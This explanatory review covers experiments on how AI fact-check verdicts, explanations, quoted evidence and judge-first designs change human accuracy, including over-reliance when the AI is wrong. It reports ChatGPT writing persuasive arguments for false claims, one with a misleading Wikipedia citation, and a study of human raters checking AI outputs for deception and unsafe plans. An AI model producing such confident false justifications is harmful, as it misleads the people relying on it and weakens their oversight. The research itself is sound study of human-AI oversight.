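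Explanations seem to have discouraged people from reading the evidence more than verdicts did. When the screen had a verdict and score but no real explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence. When it also had an explanation, 55% to 57% did. In trial sessions, people who had to say whether each claim was true often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then added a time limit and asked people to decide whether to use the AI's prediction, partly to direct their attention back to it. Every participant saw a verdict, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have helped. But the results suggest that designers can get people to read the evidence just by making it easy to reach.

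### Passages against explanations

Si and colleagues then tested five displays on 80 people recruited through Prolific. Sixteen people used each display, and each person saw 20 claims. The claims came from a game in which players write statements to fool one another. One display showed the ten Wikipedia passages, and another showed ChatGPT's explanation, which included its verdict. A third showed two ChatGPT texts, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

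| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation with verdict | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 73% of the time with passages and 74% with explanations. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did much worse than chance, while those who read the passages did slightly better than people who saw only the claim.

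People who read arguments for both sides were about as accurate as people who read passages when ChatGPT was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. ChatGPT could write a persuasive case for a false claim, such as that Joe Torre ranked third for wins among baseball managers. Torre ranks fifth, but ChatGPT's supporting text cited Wikipedia for third place, and some participants believed it.

By the method in the worked example above, these rates imply that people are more accurate with passages than with explanations only if the AI is right on less than about 70% of claims. ChatGPT was right on 78%, a higher accuracy than people achieved with either passages or explanations.

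Comparing passages alone with passages plus an explanation is a better test of the verdict's effect than comparing passages with explanations, because those two screens differ in both sources and verdict. Adding the explanation and its verdict to the passages raised accuracy from 79% to 87% when ChatGPT was right, and lowered it from 54% to 43% when ChatGPT was wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that the explanation had no benefit for people who already had the passages. Yet if ChatGPT is right 78% of the time, these rates imply an overall accuracy of about 77% with both and 73% with passages alone. With 16 people per screen, either difference could be due to chance.

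### Ten versions of the same screen

Jain and colleagues ran a larger and more realistic test. For it, they trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, write out its reasoning and give a verdict. The sentences came from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and specially trained raters supplied the reference labels.

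The participants had passed a general screening but were not trained fact-checkers. They took a short tutorial and a quiz, and those who got AI help read warnings that it could be wrong. Everyone could do their own research online, including the group with no AI help.

The researchers compared ten conditions, with about 72 people in each and nobody in more than one:

- no help from the AI
- search results only
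- search results and the quotations that the AI had selected, which was the evidence-only screen
- six combinations of the AI's other output, from a bare verdict to the full set of quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score
- a "debate" in which the AI argued that the sentence was accurate and also that it was inaccurate

The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. This table shows three of the conditions. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

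| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The evidence-only screen was the only one that helped raters when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made almost no difference, with 68.7% accuracy overall, so the benefit seems to have come from the AI's choice of quotations. The debate screen had the lowest accuracy, 64.9%. Its text was twice as long as any other screen's, and many raters may have given up on it.

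The harm from the AI's reasoning and verdict is much better established than the benefit of the quotations. The harm was so large that it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also remained when the researchers offered to double people's pay for high accuracy, so lack of effort probably wasn't the main cause. The overall benefit of the quotations had a p-value of 0.023, meaning a difference at least this large would occur 2.3% of the time if the quotations had no effect. But the researchers compared nine screens with the unassisted group, and the chance of at least one result this strong would be roughly one in five even if none of the screens had an effect. When they repeated the comparison with the accuracy bonus, accuracy was 72.4% with the quotations and 68.9% without help, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

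### Which differences come from the verdict

The screen with the verdict also showed the AI's reasoning, so the gap between 64% and 45% could come from the verdict, the reasoning, or both.

A cleaner comparison is between two screens that showed the same kinds of help, quotations and reasoning, except that one also showed verdicts. On sentences the AI got wrong, quotations and reasoning alone lowered the odds of a correct rating by between 16% and 29% compared with no help, a drop that could be due to chance. With verdicts added, the odds fell by 54%. This is the best evidence in the study that the verdict itself misleads people. The difference is a little surprising, because anyone who read the reasoning could presumably guess the verdict.

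Other pairs of screens differ only in whether they show the confidence score. Adding the score to quotations, reasoning and a verdict changed the drop in the odds from 54% to 47%, so it did no further damage there. A verdict with a score lowered the odds by 30%, while a verdict alone lowered them by between 16% and 29%. Jain and colleagues found over-reliance with the score but not without it, though the two effects may be almost the same size and fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

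None of the ten screens in the study showed the quotations with a verdict but no reasoning, so it is unclear whether adding a one-word verdict to the most successful screen would have made it less effective. That comparison would have been the most useful one for a designer.

The results on low-confidence sentences also support withholding the verdict, because a verdict is least reliable there. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some of the fuller screens did better than the quotations. This may help explain the contrary result of Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, who found that showing an AI's probability improved accuracy across claims at every level of confidence.

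### Combining human and AI ratings

Raters who saw the evidence were still less accurate than the AI across the full set of sentences. Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of human raters on the other 280 sentences.

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual raters with no AI help | 75.1% |
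| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unassisted raters on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with evidence-assisted raters on low-confidence sentences | 91.3% |

Dividing the work between people and the AI was more accurate than using either alone, because human accuracy falls less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI is unsure. But of the about 236 sentences the AI got wrong, about 125 were above the confidence threshold, where no person would see them.

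In the last two rows of the table, the result with evidence is two points higher. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the evidence-assisted ratings were collected in a later round that was open to people who had taken part before.

A further round allowed a fairer comparison, because practiced raters worked with and without AI help during the same period. By then, individual unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. The benefit of the evidence had almost disappeared, with the combined method reaching 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with evidence-assisted ones.

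The full screen still made practiced raters less accurate. Those who saw the quotations, reasoning, verdict and score were right on 70.0% of the low-confidence sentences, four points below those with no help, and the combined method fell to 88.9%. For practiced raters, the study supports withholding the AI's conclusions more strongly than it supports showing evidence.

The gain from combining ratings has also been hard to reproduce. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which shares a lead researcher with the Gemini study, reports that the same general method raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect way of choosing between them could have brought only a limited improvement.

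Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had more opportunity to correct the AI with human answers, since people were right and the AI wrong on about 13% of nearly 4,000 items. They still couldn't reliably tell when to prefer the human answer. Across 260 setups, the combined human and AI ratings were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. Most of the items involved tasks other than fact-checking, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans.

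### Does the evidence give the verdict away?

One objection is that hiding the label achieves little if the evidence points to it anyway. The quotations that Jain and colleagues showed raters had this problem. The AI ran 50 times on each sentence, and the quotations came from one run that had reached the majority verdict. If that verdict was wrong, raters saw quotations chosen by a run that had made the same mistake.

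It is sometimes fine for the evidence to reveal the AI's verdict. If a government website states that ambulances are free, the reader should agree with an AI that consulted it. The danger is that the selection is one-sided and leaves out the page that would have changed the reader's mind. The most important test is therefore how well people judge claims when the AI is wrong.

None of these experiments asked people to guess the hidden verdict, though that would be simple to do. The indirect evidence is mixed. Gajos and Mamykina's participants could clearly tell which answer a reason supported, because their choices improved at least as much without a recommendation as with one. But Jain and colleagues' raters do not seem to have simply inferred the verdict and adopted it. The quotations made them slightly more accurate when the AI was wrong, whereas adopting its verdict would have made them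 less accurate. However, this result came from low-confidence sentences, where the AI's own runs disagreed and the sources may have been mixed. When the AI is confident and wrong, the quotations could all support the wrong answer.

Text that the AI writes itself is more likely to reveal the verdict. Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to argue both sides of each claim, but it sometimes declared a claim true in the text meant to refute it. In 27% of the reasons they gave for their decisions, participants said that both texts had supported the same answer, which they usually adopted.

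Shi and colleagues tried to hide the AI's preference more carefully. They showed raters up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale but no confidence score. Even so, on questions the AI got wrong, the raters' majority vote was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for raters with no help.

On questions where the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, few of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one: 11% in a test of spotting deception and 16% in a test about values. Choosing at random between two or three answers would have done better. Either the rationales revealed which answer the AI preferred, or people and the AI found the same wrong answers convincing. The assistant also couldn't offer sources because it had no web search. On one set of factual questions, raters who used it were 26 points less accurate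 than those with no help.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a similar screen, which showed two answers with an explanation of each, and found no such harm. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though chance could explain the smaller gain. The effect of listing several answers evidently depends on the task and on how well the AI argues for each.

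Verbatim quotations look safer than model-written arguments because the AI can choose them selectively but can't invent their content. Miller's design suggests addressing selective quotation by requiring quotations on both sides. Jain and colleagues' debate screen came close to this, but it surrounded the quotations with two complete sets of reasoning and verdicts. A short screen with only the best quotations for and against a claim remains to be tested.

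### The time it takes to read

Evidence also takes longer to read than a verdict. In Si and colleagues' study, the passages came to nearly 1,900 words per claim. Participants spent an average of 2.5 minutes on each claim when they had the passages and 1.0 minute when they had ChatGPT's explanation. Those who had both took 2.7 minutes, so adding the explanation didn't save time.

Checking 1,000 claims would take about 25 hours longer with passages than with explanations. At the accuracy rates in the table above, and with ChatGPT right on 780 of the claims, people with passages would judge about 42 more claims correctly where ChatGPT was wrong, but about 62 fewer where it was right. The extra time would be worth it only if missing one of ChatGPT's errors is considerably worse than rejecting one of its correct answers.

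The balance changes if people see only the claims on which the AI is unsure. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of those. At the same rates, passages would add 76 correct answers and lose 48, a net gain of 28 per 1,000 claims.

Shorter evidence might slow people down less. Jain and colleagues' quotations were usually only a couple of sentences each, though raters who saw them still took much longer than those with no help. Every other screen also slowed raters down, including those with a verdict. Raters were slowest with search results alone, perhaps because they had to find the relevant parts themselves. An AI that picks out the important lines can therefore save some reading time without giving a verdict.

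Si and colleagues suggested showing explanations for claims where the AI is probably right and passages for claims where it is probably wrong. In their last round, Jain and colleagues tried a similar approach, combining different kinds of help at different levels of confidence. This was no more accurate than using a single kind of help, probably because the AI alone was more accurate than the people using it on the sentences where showing more might have helped.

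## The case for asking for a human judgment before revealing the verdict

An evidence-only screen protects people from wrong AI verdicts but also withholds correct ones that could help them. A judge-first design delays the verdict until people have given their own judgment, in the hope that they will think for themselves and still benefit from the AI's answer.

Asking for a judgment first helps only if people who disagree with the AI switch to its verdict more readily when it is right than when it is wrong. Someone who always switches could have saved time by accepting the verdict at once, and someone who never switches gains nothing from seeing it.

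### The procedure and its variants

A judge-first fact-check has four steps:

1. The person reads the claim and the evidence.
2. They record a label, such as true or false, and how confident they are in it.
3. The screen reveals the AI's verdict, perhaps with its confidence score.
4. The person keeps their answer or changes it.

A person checking the false claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee might skim the retrieved pages, miss the sentence about payment and record "true, 70%". The AI's verdict of "false", with 90% confidence, then appears. The person now knows that either they or the AI made a mistake, and can go back to the pages to look for it.

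Other designs also hide the verdict at first. With a delayed verdict, the person waits, for example for 30 seconds, while the screen shows a message that the AI is working. They may form an opinion in that time, but they don't have to, and the software doesn't record a first answer. With a verdict on request, the person sees the verdict only if they click a button. Someone who clicks immediately is in much the same position as someone who saw the verdict from the start, while someone who never clicks sees only the evidence.

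An organization can also have a person and the AI judge each claim separately, and send disagreements to a second reviewer. The first person never sees the verdict, so it can't lead them to abandon a right answer or help them correct a wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people are right on 70% of claims and the AI on 85%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 36 claims in every 100, and the second reviewer will need to check only those. But both will be wrong on another 4 or 5, and because they agree, nobody will look again. Asking for a person's judgment before showing them the verdict has the same weakness, since someone who sees the AI make the same mistake has no reason to reconsider.

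### What the first answer is for

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for designs that ask people to judge first, delay the AI's verdict, or show it only on request. The term comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgments. The researchers argue that people rarely study each explanation an AI gives, and instead form a general opinion of how good the AI is and act on that. Someone who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's, and a disagreement gives them a reason to read the AI's explanation closely.

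Asking for a person's judgment first is also useful even if it doesn't make them think harder, because it records what they thought before they saw the verdict. An organization can use this record to measure how accurate its raters are on their own and whether seeing the AI's verdict improves their answers. The organization also gets a human label made without the AI's influence, even if the rater then switches to the AI's answer.

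Asking for a judgment first risks committing people to a wrong answer. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of AI in medical imaging, gives several psychological reasons to expect this. People tend to stick with decisions they have put effort into and to favor evidence that supports them. Reopening a finished analysis is also tiring, much like returning to a task after an interruption. In an earlier study the paper cites, people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterward, even though reversing led to better results.

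In *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023) tested whether an AI's predictions influence how people rate tweets. They decided against asking for ratings both before and after the prediction, because they expected people to keep their first rating whatever the AI predicted.

### Weight of advice

A common measure of how far people move is the weight of advice:

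weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the person in the ambulance example thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true. The AI's estimate is 10%, and the person settles on 40%. The weight is (40 − 70)/(10 − 70), or 0.5, which means they moved halfway to the AI's estimate. The weight would be 0 if they ignored the AI and 1 if they adopted its estimate.

In this example, the claim is false, and moving halfway toward the AI's estimate brings the person to 40%, so they now correctly label it false. With a weight of 0.2, they would have ended at 58% and kept the wrong label. But if the claim had been true and the AI had still given it 10%, a weight of 0.2 would have preserved the person's correct label, while a weight of 0.5 would have changed it to the wrong one. A low weight shows that people resist the AI's advice, which helps only when the advice is wrong. The average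 weight across all claims therefore can't show whether a design helped.

A weight of 0.5 is not ideal either. If the person and a calibrated AI have independent evidence, and half of such claims are true, the log-odds rule combines 70% and 10% into about 21%, which gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.82. The ideal weight can even be above 1. When a person at 60% learns that the AI is at 80%, the rule gives 86%, because each has separate evidence that the claim is true. The rule does not apply if both have read the same page.

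The formula is unreliable when the two estimates start close together, because a small change can produce a very large weight. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, excluded cases where the gap was under five percentage points. The formula is of little use for bare true/false labels, so researchers usually count how often people switch answers.

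### Experiments on judging news

In the closest test of a judge-first fact-check, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged short news stories about COVID-19, half of them fake. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*. The data cover 480 sequences of people judging the same story one after another. Each person saw the final answers of earlier participants before giving their own.

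One group got no AI help. Another saw an AI's label, "real" or "fake", along with each story. The judge-first group recorded an answer, then saw the label and the other people's answers together. The AI, a simple text classifier far weaker than current language models, labeled 75% of the 40 stories correctly.

In the judge-first group, the AI's label had about half as much influence on the final answer as the person's own first impression. (This ratio of two influences isn't comparable to a weight of advice of 0.5.) Those first impressions were right only about 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. By Lu and colleagues' calculation, an ideal judge would have given the AI's label about 18 times as much weight as the first impression.

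Most people gave the AI less weight than their own impression, but a minority gave it more, a difference the average doesn't show. The same screen can therefore lead some people to rely on the AI too little and others too much.

Lu and colleagues compared the influence of the AI's label with that of other participants' answers. The label had the same influence as 6.1 of those answers when people saw it with the story, and 3.5 when they saw it after judging. The researchers conclude that a label influences people more when it is shown early. However, the ratio would also fall if people in the judge-first group paid more attention to one another's answers.

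In the original analysis of the experiment, people who saw the AI's label with the story were more likely to agree with it in their first answer than people who judged the story before seeing the label. By the final answer, the order made no clear difference to accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong.

A follow-up experiment included 476 people who saw nobody else's answers, which is closer to an ordinary fact-check. Among those who judged the story before seeing the label, a correct label raised accuracy by 0.34 standard deviations and an incorrect one lowered it by 0.42, compared with people who saw no label. When the label appeared with the story, the gain was 0.24 and the loss was 0.27. These estimates are too uncertain to establish that judging first makes people follow the AI more, but they don't suggest that it protects people from incorrect labels.

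This may be because people had little reason to stick to their first answer. They had a story to read but no sources to check it against, so that answer was mostly a hunch. Someone who has just read a government page about ambulance fees has a much better reason to stick to theirs. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the full procedure, in which people read evidence before they answer.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also studied misinformation, but they didn't test asking people to judge first. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers rated tweets about COVID-19 as accurate or inaccurate while an AI learned from their ratings to predict what each person would answer, whether or not that answer was correct. People's ratings matched the AI's predictions 65.6% of the time when the predictions were hidden and 74.7% when they were visible. The AI knew nothing about the facts that the person didn't, so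 this suggests that a label can shift people's answers toward it without giving them new information. However, everyone rated the tweets with hidden predictions first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference.

Their results also raise the question of whether to ask for a reason along with the first answer. When people wrote a reason for their rating of a tweet, they agreed with visible predictions no more often than with hidden ones. Writing a reason may have made them think, but people were also more likely to write one when they were already confident, and confident people are harder to sway. An experiment could separate these explanations by choosing at random which ratings need a reason.

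### Experiments on other decisions

Asking people to judge first looks somewhat better outside fact-checking. Green and Chen asked 1,156 people to estimate the risk that defendants would be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial, and another 732 to estimate the risk that borrowers would default on a loan. Each person judged 40 past cases from short profiles, and some also saw a statistical model's estimate. Each estimate was scored as 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect prediction scored 1 and a guess of 50% scored 0.75.

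| Condition | Release before trial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Model's estimate shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judge-first, initial answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judge-first, final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Of the five ways of presenting the model's estimate, judge-first gave the best scores on both tasks. Its lead over simply showing the estimate was small (p = 0.041 and p = 0.019), but encouragingly, two separate groups showed the same pattern.

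The table also shows that about two-thirds of the gain over people with no model, and three-quarters on loans, was already present in the initial answers, which people gave before seeing the model's estimate for that case. They seem to have learned from the model's estimates on earlier cases.

Fact-checkers would probably learn less in this way. The defendants were all described by the same few details, such as age and number of prior arrests, so people could apply what they learned from one case to the next. Seeing a verdict on a claim about ambulance fees doesn't help a fact-checker judge a claim about windmills. The result also suggests that the first answers recorded in a judge-first design may not be fully independent of the AI, because someone who has spent the morning looking at its verdicts may start to judge as it does.

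Judging first didn't make people better at recognizing good advice. They didn't rely on the model more when its estimates were accurate than when they were poor. Those who happened to see it perform well even rated it less accurate.

Buçinca and colleagues studied what happens when the AI is wrong. Their 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The researchers pooled these last three designs and found no reliable differences among them. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The column for right suggestions is calculated from the other two.

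| What people saw | All meals | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | about 40% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | about 72% | 8% |
| Judge-first, delay or on request | 57% | about 67% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers. But people with no AI were right 49% of the time, so the designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The judge-first group gave its first answers without help. If its results were typical of the pooled ones, many of its members must have started with the right answer and switched to the AI's wrong one, so committing to an answer evidently did not make them stick to it.

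Experts may also be easier to sway when they see the AI's output first. In *Who Goes First?*, 19 veterinary radiologists used an AI to help check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. The final answers of the eleven who saw the AI's output immediately matched it on 91% of the findings, compared with 89% for the eight who recorded a diagnosis first.

That gap looks tiny because most findings were absent and everyone agreed about them. When the AI flagged a problem, radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 65% of the time if they judged first. The AI flagged any finding it rated at 60% or more, so the researchers could estimate the flag's effect by comparing findings just above and below that cutoff. The flag made radiologists 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding when they saw the flag from the start, and 11 points more likely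 when they judged first.

Radiologists don't always do better when the AI's flags influence them less. The AI flagged 11% of the possible findings, while a panel of experts had found only 7%, so at least a third of its flags were false alarms. But many of the others were right, and a radiologist who resists every flag equally will miss real problems. With so few participants, all of these differences are tentative.

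The timing of advice has also mattered in simulated court cases. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants and received advice from a supposed AI either before or after making their own judgment. Wrong advice did more harm when it came first. However, *Who Goes First?* cites an earlier experiment, similar to Green and Chen's, that detected no difference between the two orders.

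### Errors avoided and good advice lost

In the meal experiment, the forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when it was right. At those rates, they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, which is why overall accuracy was almost the same with and without them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured 86.4% accuracy for a newer fact-checking model, and at that level the forcing designs would lower overall accuracy by nearly two points. However, the meal experiment involved a different task and a weaker AI, so its rates are only a rough guide to fact-checking.

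The same problem appears in the example of a person who is right on 70% of claims and an AI that is right on 85%. They disagree on 36 of every 100 claims, and the AI is right in about 25 of those and the person in about 11. If the person is quite a good judge of the AI's advice, and switches in 70% of the cases where the AI is right and keeps their own answer in 70% of the cases where it is wrong, their final accuracy is 84.7%. That is far better than the 70% they would get alone, but no better than the 85% they would get by accepting every verdict.

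The design makes more sense for claims the AI is unsure about. If the AI is right on only 60% of those claims and nothing else changes, the person ends up right on about 74%, more than either the person or the AI alone.

Judging first also takes longer, because people have to finish their own check before they see the verdict. In Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's experiment, people with no AI output took 48 seconds per claim. If we assume a second look adds 15 seconds, 1,000 claims would take 17.5 hours, compared with 12.5 hours at the pace of people who saw the AI's output from the start. Asking for the second look only when the person and the AI disagree would reduce the 17.5 hours to about 15 in the example above, and would lose very little, because people seldom have reason to change an answer that matches the AI's.

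People may also dislike the extra step. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than a suggestion shown immediately (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also reported slightly less trust in the system and willingness to use it, though chance could explain those differences. Paid raters will use whatever screen their employer gives them, but an ordinary reader checking a chatbot's answer can close a tool that requires an opinion first.

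The people who stay may not benefit equally. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy mental effort got the whole task right, including choosing the best replacement, 11% of the time with the forcing designs and 2% with an immediate suggestion. Among participants who enjoy it less, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

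## Do fact-checkers follow a displayed verdict too much or too little?

Hiding or delaying a verdict makes most sense if people follow verdicts too readily. Some evidence suggests they do. In the Gemini study, for example, raters did much worse after seeing the AI's wrong conclusions. But Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people gave too little weight to an AI's probabilities. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people agree with an AI for different reasons and researchers judge that agreement by different standards.

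### Four reasons to agree with a verdict

If someone checking the ambulance claim sees the verdict "false" and then marks the claim false, one possible reason is anchoring. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although the number had no bearing on the answer.

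A person who follows an AI's verdict may have updated their opinion reasonably, since the verdict usually carries information. They may also have saved effort by reading the verdict and skipping the pages. Or they may have read the pages with the verdict in mind and stopped at the first sentence that seemed to confirm it. The final answer is the same in each case, so researchers need other observations to tell the cases apart.

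| Reason for agreeing | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Answers move toward a verdict that people know is random |
| Reasonable updating | Answers move further toward an AI that people know is more accurate, and not at all toward a random verdict |
| Reduced effort | People read less when they see a verdict, and its effect shrinks if everyone has to read the same pages |
| Search for confirmation | People read as much as before but choose pages or passages that support the verdict |

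The double counting that Amin and colleagues modeled can also look like anchoring, but a person who double counts would still ignore a random verdict.

People's own accounts suggest that several of these processes operate at once. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology trainees why they had changed their assessment of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. They split fairly evenly between those who had overlooked something the AI highlighted, those who trusted the AI more than themselves, and those with other or unclear reasons. When trainees changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), some participants said they mostly followed the AI, some used its answer as a starting point, some checked it after deciding for themselves, and some mostly ignored it.

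### More time to disagree

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested the idea that people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it until they run out of time. They trained 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class from ten facts, such as past failures and absences. The workers then judged 36 students with an AI's prediction shown. For eight students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Each worker had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and couldn't move on early.

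People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. They disagreed with the predictions for the other students about 10% of the time however long they had, so extra time didn't just make them more likely to disagree in general.

This fits anchoring, but people who ignored the AI would also do better with more time to read ten facts. A second experiment, with 479 people, included a group that saw no predictions. For students the AI got wrong with low confidence, this group was right 61.8% of the time. People who saw the AI's prediction and had the same 25 seconds were right only 37.5% of the time, a gap that lack of time can't explain.

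Reasonable updating on a false accuracy figure could explain much of it, though. To encourage anchoring, the researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, when its real accuracy in this experiment was 60%. By the log-odds rule, a person who is 60% sure of their own answer and believes the AI is 85% accurate should switch to the AI's answer and be about 79% sure of it.

Rastogi and colleagues also define anchoring mathematically, as giving the AI's output a weight above 1 when combining it with other evidence. The fact-checkers in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's study gave the AI's output a weight of about 0.8, so by this definition they did not anchor on average.

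### Better judgment or more suspicion

A verdict can make people better at telling true claims from false ones, or it can just make them more inclined to call everything false. Signal detection theory separates the two. It starts from two rates: H, how often a person calls false claims false, and F, how often they call true claims false. It then calculates

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z is 0 for a rate of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

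The theory assumes that each claim gives the person some impression of falsehood, and that they call it false if the impression is stronger than their threshold. d′ measures how far apart true and false claims are in their mind, and is 0 if they can't tell the difference. c is the position of the threshold, which is negative for someone inclined to answer "false" and positive for someone inclined to answer "true".

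In this invented example, a person's threshold moves while their ability to discriminate stays the same. The last column uses the share of false claims that Niwa and colleagues found in chatbot answers.

| Person's state | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy if 50% of claims are false | Accuracy if 21% are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| More suspicious | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% | 57% |
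| Less suspicious | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 67% | 77% |

Suppose an AI calls too many claims false, and its users become suspicious of everything. A researcher who tested only false claims would see accuracy rise from 69% to 84% and conclude that the AI had helped. But the users would also reject half of all true claims, and would be much less accurate on a typical chatbot answer. Verdicts that help people tell true claims from false ones would raise H more than F, and so raise d′.

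A tilt toward one answer isn't necessarily a mistake. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's first group saw the AI's exact probabilities, they were right on 73.5% of claims and called 69.6% of them true. Since about 65.4% of the claims were true, they must have called about 56% of the false claims false (H) and about 17% of the true ones false (F), which gives a d′ of 1.1 and a c of 0.4. With that d′ and so many true claims, the most accurate threshold would be at a c of about 0.6. So although they missed nearly half of the false claims, they called claims false slightly too often, if anything.

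### Following a weak model's mistakes

An early fact-checking experiment shows that misleading labels can influence people who have better evidence in front of them. In *Believe it or not*, Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues (2018) built a system that predicted whether each news headline supported or denied a claim, estimated how reliable each source was, and combined these into a verdict. Its headline labels and verdicts were each right about 70% of the time.

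The researchers asked 113 online workers to judge five claims. Everyone saw the headlines and their sources, and one group also saw the system's labels for them. Both groups then saw the overall verdict and could revise their answers.

One false claim was that the golfer Tiger Woods was serving a suspension for failing a drug test. Many of the headlines denied it, but the system mislabeled 80% of the headlines. Its training data included many articles that supported a different claim about Woods, so it treated his name as a sign of support.

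The labels affected people even though they could read these headlines for themselves. Across the five claims, each wrong label raised the odds of a larger error by about 8%, while each right label lowered them by about 5%, though chance could explain that benefit. The overall verdict then changed people's answers more if they hadn't seen the labels. The labels had already given the others much of the information behind the verdict, so their smaller change need not mean they were stubborn.

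Nguyen and colleagues think people trusted the system too much. They also mention another possible explanation, which is that workers were paid a flat $1.25, so copying the system was the quickest way to earn it. They believe only a small minority did this. The data can't rule out a milder form, in which people read the headlines less carefully because the labels seemed to have already settled whether they were true.

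In a second experiment, 58 of 109 people could correct the system's labels with sliders and watch the verdict change. They scored 1.7 points more per claim than the others, on a scale where a confident right answer earned 20, but the difference could be due to chance. They tended to do better on the three claims where the system was less accurate, while some did worse on the two it got right. The experiment showed no sign that people who used the sliders did better than those who had them but didn't use them. The researchers suggest that seeing the system's mistakes on the first claim may have taught people to question it on later ones.

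### AI fact-checks of news headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that people followed an AI's verdicts too much in some cases and too little in others. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true, and asked some participants whether they believed each one and others whether they would share it. Some saw a ChatGPT fact-check under every headline, some could click to see it, and some saw none.

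This version of ChatGPT, from early 2023 and running on GPT-3.5, was much better at identifying false headlines than at confirming true ones. It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain verdicts on the other two. It labeled three of the 20 true headlines as true and four as false, and gave uncertain verdicts on the other 13.

The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. This equals H − F. It was 4.5 points lower among people who saw every AI fact-check than among those who saw none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The average conceals some larger effects:

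| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| True | "False" | Down 12.8 points |
| True | Unsure | No clear change |
| True | "True" | No clear change |
| False | Unsure | Up 9.1 points |
| False | "False" | No clear change |

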